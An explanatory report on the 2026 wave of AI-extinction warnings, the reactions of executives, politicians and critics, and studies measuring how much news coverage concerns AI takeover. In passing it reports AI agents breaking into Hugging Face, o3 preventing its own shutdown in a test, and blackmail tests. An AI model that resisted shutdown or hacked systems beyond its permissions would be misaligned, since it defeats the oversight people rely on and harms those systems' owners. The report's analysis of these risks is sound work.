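Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his essay of 12 September. AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

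- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, so the extra time would have achieved little.

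Other chief executives responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about "pacing" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct". The headline *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) is accurate, but Altman's promise about evaluators was the only specific one in these replies.

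Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, and formally unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would outlaw developing superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. According to SmarterArticles, its penalties are modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

President Trump rejected the warnings. By 11 September he had said that extinction did not concern him but losing the AI race did (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). On 13 September he blamed "very negative forces" for what he considered exaggerated concerns about AI (CNA, 2026, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*). The next day he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and told a technology conference by phone that "the robots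 will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

### Why this warning spread

Hardly anything in the posts was new. Hubinger had said in a 2022 talk that if an AI thought it could kill people, he expected it would ("it just murders us"). He was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, before he joined Anthropic. Newton credits Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post with pointing out that Hubinger had posted such warnings for years.

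On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Hinton. The New York Times' headline was "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", and the BBC's was "Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn". Both are fair summaries, although they mention the danger and leave out the call to make it a priority. The statement was news around the world, so the difference in 2026 was the scale and persistence of the coverage.

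| | Hubinger's talk, 2022 | Joint statement, May 2023 | Posts, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | One researcher at a small institute | Hundreds of signatories, including company heads | A researcher who had just resigned, and a team leader still in his job |
| Probability | None in the quoted remark | None | More than 10% (Hubinger) |
| Period | None in the quoted remark | None | By 2030 (Coxon), within ten years (Hubinger) |
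| Who is to blame | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Recent incident to point to | None | None | The break-ins disclosed in July 2026 |

The posts gave reporters a number, a date, a culprit and a person to interview. The 2023 statement had none of these, because its drafters wanted a sentence that people with very different views could sign.

An insider's resignation was not enough by itself to attract much attention. Newton remembers only "a minor stir" when a safety researcher, distressed about the pace of progress, left Anthropic in February 2026 to study poetry. Coxon was more junior than many who had left before him, but he accused two named companies of recklessness, and a senior employee of one of them promptly agreed in public. Such public agreement was unusual, and it made the story much harder to dismiss as one man's grievance.

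The Hugging Face affair happened between the two resignations and is probably the most important background cause. In 2023 readers had to imagine an AI that ignored its instructions and broke into computers, but by September 2026 two companies had admitted that theirs had done it. But no comparable panic about extinction followed when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, seven weeks before Coxon's post, or when the long reports came out, almost two weeks before it. The break-in made people readier to believe the warning that the two researchers then gave.

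The comparison with February is at most suggestive, because much else had changed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published his own warning about self-improving AI. On the day Coxon resigned, news also spread that 10,000 OpenAI agents had made progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Josh of Arc (2026) lists this among the week's events in *What the Hell Happened This Week?* and notes that early posts exaggerated the result.

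Newton also cites a general turn in public opinion against AI. That may have helped the story last, but it doesn't explain the timing well. In Pew's surveys, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and the share was much the same in mid-2026. The writer Claire Berlinski did not agree that the public had moved at all. Introducing Josh of Arc's essay to her readers, she saw "a minor social media brouhaha" that would have no effect in Congress.

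### What "more than ten per cent" means

Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes something. In betting terms, someone who gives an event a 10% chance should think it fair to risk £1 to win £9. A bet on extinction could not be settled this way, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

Palisade ran its shutdown test on OpenAI's o3 100 times and counted 7 runs in which the model prevented its shutdown. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no cases from which to measure a frequency.

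Some forecasters can use their track record to show that their personal probabilities are reliable. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about ten of them. Hubinger's estimate concerns a single event, so it has no such record. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not prove the estimate wrong, because he thought survival was the more likely outcome.

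Estimates like this often combine several guesses, though Hubinger's reply gave no breakdown. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, a 50% chance that it is misaligned, and a 40% chance that a misaligned one kills everybody. Multiplying these gives 10%. Guesses of 70%, 70% and 60% give 29%, and guesses of 30%, 30% and 20% give under 2%. Reasonable people could hold any of these three sets of guesses, so the final figure is much less precise than it appears.

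The risk also depends on what people do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. If the risk were 18% in an unrestrained race and 2% after a slowdown, somebody who thought the two equally likely would put the overall risk at 10%. Knowing the difference between the two scenarios would be far more useful to a government than knowing the average.

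Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who writes the blog Digifesto, has a more basic objection, which is that "AI" is far too vague a term for a claim about extinction. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down into a hazard, the things exposed to it, and their vulnerability to it. In the September warnings, everyone alive is exposed, but the hazard is only "AI". Coxon did write that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and to acquire "real power and resources". That covers ability and part of access, two of the four assumptions in a takeover story. In the posts that the press quoted, neither man explained why people would be unable to stop such a system, or how everyone would die.

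Even so, the figure has some value. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the world's eight billion people is eight million. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself would save only about 800,000.

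His reasoning works whether the original risk is 10% or 1%, so a rough estimate can be enough to justify research. But it works equally well for any threat to all of humanity that somebody could plausibly reduce, however thin the evidence for that threat. It supports studying the question, but not Hubinger's number in particular.

### What headlines did to the number

Tom's Hardware reported Hubinger's estimate accurately in its headline. Auton AI News, an AI news site, ran Chen (2026) under the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which gets the speaker, the figure and the period wrong. The estimate was Hubinger's, he said more than 10%, and his ten-year period ends in 2036. The article itself gives the right name and period, so the headline probably combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's "end of the decade".

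Moving the date makes the claim stronger. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year and a little over 4% by the end of 2030. The yearly risk would have to be more than twice as high to reach 10% by then.

Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reported that "some experts privately fear" a double-digit risk, but its source was one man's public post. The headline of Chivers (2026) in Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, is about extinction, but the line beneath it quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is a takeover that people might survive.

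### Did reporters test the claims?

The technology writer Karl Bode accused the press of passing on the companies' claims without checking them. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) called the threat of extinction "completely unsubstantiated" and said the people making the claim lacked the experience and credentials to make it. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the technology industry had "convinced the press to hyperventilate".

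The *Newsnight* exchange supports him. Hinton endorsed a number that nobody can measure, and the presenter reacted with astonishment when she could have asked how he would arrive at such a figure himself. Reporters could also have checked Coxon's most quoted sentence, because it is a claim about what AI developers believe. The large surveys of AI researchers had found a typical estimate of about 5%, mostly with no deadline, so "could kill us all" fits many researchers' views but "by the end of the decade" fits far fewer. Those surveys covered published researchers in general, and employees of the leading companies may be more worried.

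Other coverage was better than Bode acknowledges. The Guardian consulted sceptics, including Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called *Terminator* scenarios a distraction from real issues. The Associated Press reported suspicions that such warnings are meant to make AI products seem all-powerful.

Bode was also careless with the claims he criticized. He wrote that Coxon expected software to "gain full human-level awareness" and that Hubinger had estimated the chance of its becoming sentient and killing everyone. The posts quoted in the press do not mention awareness or sentience, so showing that software isn't conscious does not rebut them, or the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. Bode's better point is that the coverage drew attention away from other problems. He accepts that criminals could use agents to attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon, and he thinks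 weak regulators deserve far more attention than an AI takeover.

The science writer Philip Ball goes further and argues that the AI industry imposed the story. He says that companies have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and that reporters assume the people who make a technology know best. The earlier article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

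Ball is right that expertise in building AI does not cover the whole question. Coxon's experience of pretraining is a good reason to listen to him on how fast models are improving. It gives him little insight into how armies, banks or internet companies would respond to an attack, and the chance of extinction depends on that too. But the industry did not invent the story. Ball himself traces it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to the physicist Stephen Hawking, and neither man was selling AI. Companies have since amplified the story and chosen when to repeat it.

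### Stuart Russell's case

Stuart Russell, whom the Guardian consulted in September, is a useful test of Ball's argument because he is a professor at Berkeley and his case does not depend on inside knowledge of any company. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that the usual way of building AI is mistaken because people give a machine a fixed objective but can never state everything they care about. He gives the simple example of an agent that fetches coffee.

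Russell thinks a solution exists, but reporters leave this out when they list him among the pessimists. He proposes that the machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance to its being worth −10 points. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2 points. Letting the owner switch it off whenever the plan is bad has an expected value of 6 points, so the machine has a reason not to disable the switch.

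This works only if the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one and the machine is uncertain. Nobody knows how to guarantee either condition with a large language model. Russell's case is therefore good support for the claim that alignment is a real and unsolved problem, but it doesn't include a probability for the next ten years or any other period.

### An echo chamber with a record of false alarms

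Sharp thinks the public should treat leading AI developers as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". He describes an industry concentrated in San Francisco whose members confirm one another's fears, and he lists alarms that came to nothing. These include the alarm over GPT-2 and Amodei's warning in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%.

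The objection that the warnings come from an echo chamber is a serious one. Newton, who is far more sympathetic to the warnings, writes that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts people to the company. If worried people choose to work there and then influence one another, their agreement is weak evidence that the worry is justified. Zeteo's list of nine experts who think AI could kill everyone has the same weakness, since many of them work or have worked at the same few companies.

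The list of false alarms is less convincing. GPT-2 is a fair example, but Amodei's forecast about jobs is not, because its window of one to five years runs until 2030.

Sharp also objects that the fears depend on people being "completely powerless to intervene". This is his strongest point, and the September posts did not answer it. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. That is worrying, but governments, rival companies and network operators could also act, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why all of them would fail.

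### Was the campaign orchestrated?

Some conservative writers concluded that somebody had orchestrated the alarm. In *The Birth of a Panic*, on the site PJ Media, Thorne (2026) asked how a warning from an unknown researcher could spread so fast, and compared it with earlier "waves of hysteria" over issues such as climate change and COVID. She quoted the physicist Andrew Côté, who believes that nearly every recent moral panic is "a politically funded operation". In *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, on HotAir, Welborn (2026) excerpted an editorial from the site Issues & Insights, which argues that there are "no accidents" in public relations and so the panic "can't be organic". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts suggested a "psyop" connected with the coming elections.

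Speed is poor evidence of planning, because popular posts spread fast with or without it. In a 2006 experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people choose songs to download. They divided many of the listeners into eight separate groups, whose members could see what others in their group had chosen. Different songs became hits in different groups. Small early advantages grew without an organizer because people copied one another. Hubinger's reply gave Coxon's post a large early advantage.

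The extract on HotAir also lists warnings from 2023, 2014 and the 1965 novel *Dune*. If a hidden organizer could start a panic at will, it is odd that so many earlier warnings had much less effect. Good evidence of a campaign would be messages arranging the posts in advance, payments to the people involved, or networks of fake accounts spreading the posts, rather than suddenness alone.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Some funded organizations want strict limits on AI, Sanders and Casar had already announced their bill, and Coxon evidently wanted publicity, since he gave interviews. Campaigners used his resignation to promote their cause. This is ordinary politics, and it doesn't imply that anyone invented the fear. Hubinger's remarks in 2022 are good evidence that at least his fear is sincere.

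### The companies' motives

A more plausible suspicion is that the warnings serve the companies. Newton accepts that AI companies are "flawed messengers" who can be accused of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that suit them. Anthropic was worth $965 billion and was preparing to sell its shares to the public, and a warning that its product could end the world also suggests that the product is powerful. Newton still argues that people should take the warnings seriously, because the agents' break-ins are facts whatever the companies' motives. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

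Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". A common reply to people who suspect that such warnings are marketing is that telling customers your product may kill them is an odd way to sell it. The strength of that reply depends on who is giving the warning. It is strong for Coxon, who was accusing both of his former employers of irresponsibility. It is fairly strong for Hubinger, because a marketing department would not choose the sentence "we do not yet have a plan" and because he held the same view before Anthropic employed him.

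It is weakest for Amodei, who paired his warning with a policy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its head proposed that everyone slow down. A general slowdown could preserve its lead. Amodei partly acknowledges this, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but he still objects because he doubts that the industry should police itself.

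Amodei's emphasis has also shifted. In January 2026 he criticized the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but also wrote that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The Hugging Face break-in came between his January and September essays and could explain the stronger tone of the second. A cynic could instead attribute it to the approaching share sale, but publishing a warning of catastrophe just before asking investors for money is risky. Trump similarly asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies.

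A person's motive is a reason to give less weight to what they say, but it doesn't change evidence that others can check. Hugging Face, for example, had its own records of the break-in. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% this way, so his incentives and social circle matter more.

In November Amodei put forward principles for legislation that would require outside evaluators, risk assessments, testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The evaluators could eventually make the companies easier to check, and if they can see inside a company and are free to publish, they would at least give reporters a source other than the company itself. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports slowing down, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

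## How much of the coverage is about takeover

The best estimate so far is that about 3% of English-language articles on AI between January 2022 and October 2024 raised a threat to humanity's existence or to its control over AI. Researchers measure this through content analysis, which means taking a large sample of AI news and counting what it contains. Searching only for takeover stories would turn up plenty of them without showing how common they are. Some studies report figures of 37% or 40%, but those measure danger in general or negative tone.

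### Tone, risk and takeover

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between January and May 2023. Three of them show why the measures differ:

- The Times ran "Cleverest chatbot flunks French philosophy exam". The tone is negative, but nobody is in danger.
- The Daily Mail ran "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Losing a job is a real risk, but the bots do not take control of anything.
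- The Independent ran "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'". This headline does concern extinction.

A count of negative headlines could include all three. A count of stories about risks would exclude the one about the philosophy exam, and a count of stories about extinction would include only Musk's warning.

Roe and Perkins sorted the headlines into themes. The largest, "Impending Danger", had 248 headlines, or 37%. It includes both the Daily Mail's headline about jobs and the Independent's about annihilation, and Roe and Perkins give no separate figure for takeover or extinction. Another 26% of the headlines explained what AI is or announced a new feature, and 13% described something useful it could do. "Impending Danger" made up 47% of the headlines in The Times but only 29% in the Daily Mail, so alarm was not confined to the tabloids. The Mail's figure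 is uncertain because the paper supplied only about 30 headlines.

The largest study of headlines, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (Samuel, Khanna and colleagues, 2025), measured their tone. It used language models and other software to classify nearly 70,000 headlines, and found that fearful and negative language was persistent. According to SuchScience, a site that summarizes research, the headlines dated from November 2020 to February 2024, and 39.7% of them were negative. This figure does not show how many were about takeover, because a headline about a chatbot's mistake can be as negative as one about extinction.

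An earlier version of the paper, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), called the negativity "unreasonable". That judgement needs a standard of comparison. Roe and Perkins cite a study that classed 52% of coronavirus headlines in 2020 as negative. AI coverage would look fairly mild by that standard, although the two studies used different methods. The paper also compares frightening headlines to a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice, meaning that a few could do great harm. Counting headlines cannot test this claim, because it is about their effect on readers.

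### Danger before and after ChatGPT

Two studies compared coverage in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, the Daily Mail, Fox News and The Times of India. A program then labelled each sentence that mentioned AI with "semantic frames". A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles in it. For example, the word "warning" implies a speaker and a danger.

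The researchers chose a list of danger-related frames, such as warning, theft, weapons and killing. The share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Longer articles could explain part of this rise, because the later ones mentioned AI a third more often and so had more chances to include such a frame. But danger-related frames also rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, which article length would not explain.

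These frames cover far more than takeover. One of the paper's examples of a warning is a sentence about artists who advise against using AI-generated images. In other sentences, AI protects against a danger. Two annotators read 400 of the danger-related sentences. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of those published before the launch (35% and 31%) and about two-thirds of those published afterwards (64% and 67.5%). Much of the increase came from practical dangers such as fraud. Threats too vague to classify also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. Some of these may have hinted at a takeover, but readers can't tell when a sentence mentions only "the dangers of AI".

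Ryazanov and colleagues' closest measure of takeover coverage is a count of articles that mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). It is a loose proxy, because an article can mention AGI simply as a company's goal. About 1.9% of the articles on AI mentioned AGI in each half of the year. The number of such articles still rose from 15 to 100, because the sites published more than six times as many articles on AI after the launch.

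### The share of stories about extinction

The estimate of 3% comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They downloaded 42,853 English-language articles on AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative impact of AI, summarized the impacts and sorted them into categories. The researchers analysed the six categories that the model recognized best.

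The percentages in their paper are shares of the articles that reported harm. The table's last column converts them into shares of all the AI articles by multiplying by 16,312 ÷ 42,853, or about 0.38.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
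| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, use of water | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The existential category includes extinction, loss of control, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests, so the share for takeover alone must be smaller than 2.8%, unless the model missed many such stories. When the researchers checked 1,060 of the model's decisions, about 15% were plainly wrong. In each of the six categories, it found at least 70% of the cases that the human coders identified, but in some categories a third or more of the cases it reported did not match the coders' choice. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so the category's true share could be somewhat above or below 2.8%,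 but it is very unlikely to be near 37%.

Allaham and colleagues conclude that existential risk is a small but not insignificant part of the news. That seems right, since somebody who reads ten articles on AI a week would see about 14 a year that mention it.

### How an "AI anxiety index" works

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) tried to measure AI anxiety, which they define as the unease that comes from portraying AI as a sort of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of people. They studied 1,682 headlines published between June 2022 and May 2023 in ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States.

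They built the index in four steps.

1. They recorded features of each headline and kept nine. The features they looked for included whether AI is the grammatical subject, whether its verb describes a human action, and whether the headline has a question mark, a pronoun or a word about the future or uncertainty. They also measured how easy the headline is to read, and counted the names in it, since they assumed that specific people and places make a story less unsettling. GPT-4o checked for four negative scenarios: AI dehumanizes people, escapes their control, makes them obsolete, or helps somebody to do harm.
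2. They standardized each feature, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If 10% of headlines had a question mark, for example, the average would be 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3. A headline with a question mark would score (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.3 = 3, and one without would score about −0.33.
3. They applied principal component analysis, which looks for features that tend to occur together and gives each a weight. The first component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between headlines. The second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. With only two features that have a correlation of 0.6, the first component would weight them equally and capture 80% of the variation.
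4. They added each headline's scores on the first three components and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

To show what affects the index, the table uses a simpler version that gives a headline one point for each of seven features, without weights. It scores two headlines that Sanguinetti and Palomo quote, "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women", from El País, and "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?", from The New York Times.

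| Feature | El País | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the subject | 1 | 1 |
| AI performs a human action | 0 | 0 |
| Word about the future or uncertainty | 0 | 1 ("should") |
| Question mark | 0 | 1 |
| Personal or possessive pronoun | 0 | 1 ("it") |
| No named person, place or organization | 1 | 1 |
| Negative scenario | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 5 |

Another scorer might give El País a point for "to detect", which can refer to the future, or decide that The New York Times hints at a loss of control. Trusted Reviews' 2015 headline, "Robots could dominate humanity by 2025, says futurist", would also get 5 points, for its subject, its verb, the word "could", the lack of a name and the negative scenario. A sober question about regulation and a prediction of robot rule therefore get the same total. The real index uses weights, so its scores would differ, but it also combines a headline's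 style and subject.

By this index, anxiety rose by 10.6% after the launch of ChatGPT. It fell by 6.8% in the national papers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that papers which had rarely covered AI were less prepared to cover it well when the subject suddenly became popular.

There is reason to treat these percentages cautiously, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary and a percentage change therefore has no fixed meaning. A move from 2.0 to 2.2 is a rise of 10%, but if the same scale ran from 10 to 20, the move would be from 12.0 to 12.2, a rise of less than 2%.

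The regional rise also depends on which papers published most. It was larger than the rise at La Voz de Galicia (59%), the San Francisco Chronicle (50%), Münchner Merkur (19%) or the Manchester Evening News (16%), and the fifth paper, Ouest France, published few articles on AI. La Voz de Galicia, which had the least anxious coverage of the ten papers, only doubled its AI headlines, while Münchner Merkur published nearly 38 times as many as before, so the regional average would have risen even if no paper had changed its style.

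The nine features are also only loosely related. Their McDonald's omega, a standard measure of whether items reflect one underlying quality, was 0.587, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. No one asked readers whether the high-scoring headlines made them anxious. For instance, an easily readable headline scores higher because the index treats simple wording as a sign of clickbait. The index is a reasonable measure of a certain style of headline, but a poor guide to the number of takeover stories. GPT-4o answered a separate question about AI escaping control, but the index combines that answer with the answers about the other three scenarios.

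### Does the press promote AI more than it frightens people?

Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, argues in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that research mostly contradicts the many people in the technology industry who complain that the press is obsessed with killer robots. In the institute's own study of British coverage in 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage that focused on economics.

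Most of that research predates ChatGPT, and the later evidence is mixed. Sanguinetti and Palomo found that positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones after the launch, although the gap had narrowed. Roe and Perkins found nearly three times as many headlines about impending danger as about useful abilities. Their sample was entirely British and ended in May 2023, when there were five times as many AI headlines as in January.

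Promotion and alarm can also appear in the same story, so evidence of promotion does not rule out alarm. The Independent's headline about TruthGPT announces a product and mentions annihilation. Roe and Perkins counted it as danger, but by the Reuters Institute's method it would probably count as industry news.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, looking for a pattern that the argument about hype had missed. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers presented AI as inevitable but its consequences as uncertain, and all three compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies, because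 it left little room for people who want to resist the technology altogether. The finding does not include a count of stories about extinction, but it suggests that existential fears appeared in serious newspapers too, as part of a wider story about power.

### Countries and politics

The emphasis on existential risk varies moderately between regions. Among articles reporting harm in the 27-country study, it appeared in 9.0% of those from Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% of those from North America, and was least common in those from Africa. The study covered only news in English, so the European figure is weak evidence about the news most French, German or Polish people read.

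Political leaning made a similar difference. Outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check places on the right mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of such articles, compared with 6.8% for those on the left. The most striking figure, 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, is probably due to a small sample. The same outlets mentioned societal risks in 61.5% of articles, and both percentages would fit a sample of just 13 articles, three of which mentioned existential risk.

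*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, examined six countries more closely. It analysed 12,385 articles from the same period that reported harm, using a different list of risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse of AI was most prominent in Australia (38.6%) and least prominent in the United States (31.1%). Discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5% in India to 25.9% in Israel.

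In this list, extinction belongs to a broad category of safety, failures and limitations, which made up 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. The category also covers unreliable systems, so these figures are consistent with the 7.2% for existential risk in the larger study. Within this category, American outlets on the right concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while those on the left wrote more about AI's flaws, such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards.

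There is less evidence about China's state-aligned media. Nielsen cites a comparison by Weili Wang and colleagues of British, Chinese and Indian coverage from 2011 to 2022, which found that each country's debate reflected its own priorities, hopes and fears. Sanguinetti and Palomo list a 2022 study by Zeng and colleagues among those that found mostly positive coverage. The study examined the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, and posts on the messaging service WeChat. These findings are consistent with a government that promotes AI as a national goal, but they do not show how often Chinese state media write about a takeover.

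### What the studies leave out

The table compares the studies that counted articles or headlines.

| Study | Material | Data end in | Nearest figure to a takeover share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 42,853 articles | October 2024 | Existential risk in 7.2% of articles reporting harm, about 2.8% of all |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 31,252 articles | October 2024 | None, because extinction is part of a wider category |
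| Samuel and colleagues | Nearly 70,000 headlines | February 2024 | 39.7% negative in tone |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles | May 2023 | AGI mentioned in about 1.9% |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | 1,682 headlines | May 2023 | None, because the index merges four scenarios |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 headlines | May 2023 | None, because the danger theme includes job losses |

Three of these studies looked only at headlines. When a reviewer asked Sanguinetti and Palomo why that was enough, they replied that a headline's limitations make it a good place to look for distortion. That is a fair reason to study headlines, but the results do not describe whole articles. *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* cites earlier research which found that articles often quoted a prominent person on the threat to humanity, then almost always rejected the claim. Supercar Blondie's article on Moltbook followed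 much the same pattern.

The studies of whole articles have a different gap, because they cover only what researchers can download. The 27-country study obtained the text of only 26% of the articles on its final list, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. Ryazanov and colleagues left out The New York Times and The Washington Post, which require subscriptions. Their 18 sites also do not include LADbible, Dexerto or Supercar Blondie, which ran some of the most sensational headlines about AI. All these studies count each article once, regardless of how many people read it.

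Social media and video are largely missing too. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is an exception. It analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million posts from verified accounts on Twitter, now X, using software to group words that tend to appear in similar contexts. One group from Twitter, labelled "Existential Risk", includes "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". One from the newspapers, labelled "Dystopia", includes "science fiction". In general, the newspapers wrote relatively more about components of AI systems, such as smart speakers, and the Twitter accounts wrote relatively more about AI's effects on society. People who follow the subject on social media may therefore see a different mixture of topics from newspaper readers.

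Anthis and colleagues published their work in October 2026, but the newspaper articles they studied end in June 2024 and the Twitter posts in April 2023. None of the counts discussed here covers the blackmail tests, Moltbook, the Hugging Face break-in or the extinction warnings of September 2026. The share may well have risen since, but even a count for all of 2026 could hide a brief surge. For example, if a newspaper published 100 articles on AI every week and three were usually about extinction, a jump to 30 in one week would raise the share for the year only from 3% to 3.5%.

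## Whether the coverage makes people afraid

Experiments provide fairly good evidence that reading a few headlines about human extinction makes people rate that risk slightly higher immediately afterwards. It is much harder to tell whether years of such coverage have made the public afraid, because polls rarely record the reasons for people's views, and AI itself was changing while the coverage grew.

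### Experiments with headlines

In the largest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read differed in content but not in style.

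People were randomly assigned what to read, so a clear difference between the groups' answers is good evidence that the reading caused it. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected people's ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 |
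| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 (weak evidence) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 (weak evidence) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

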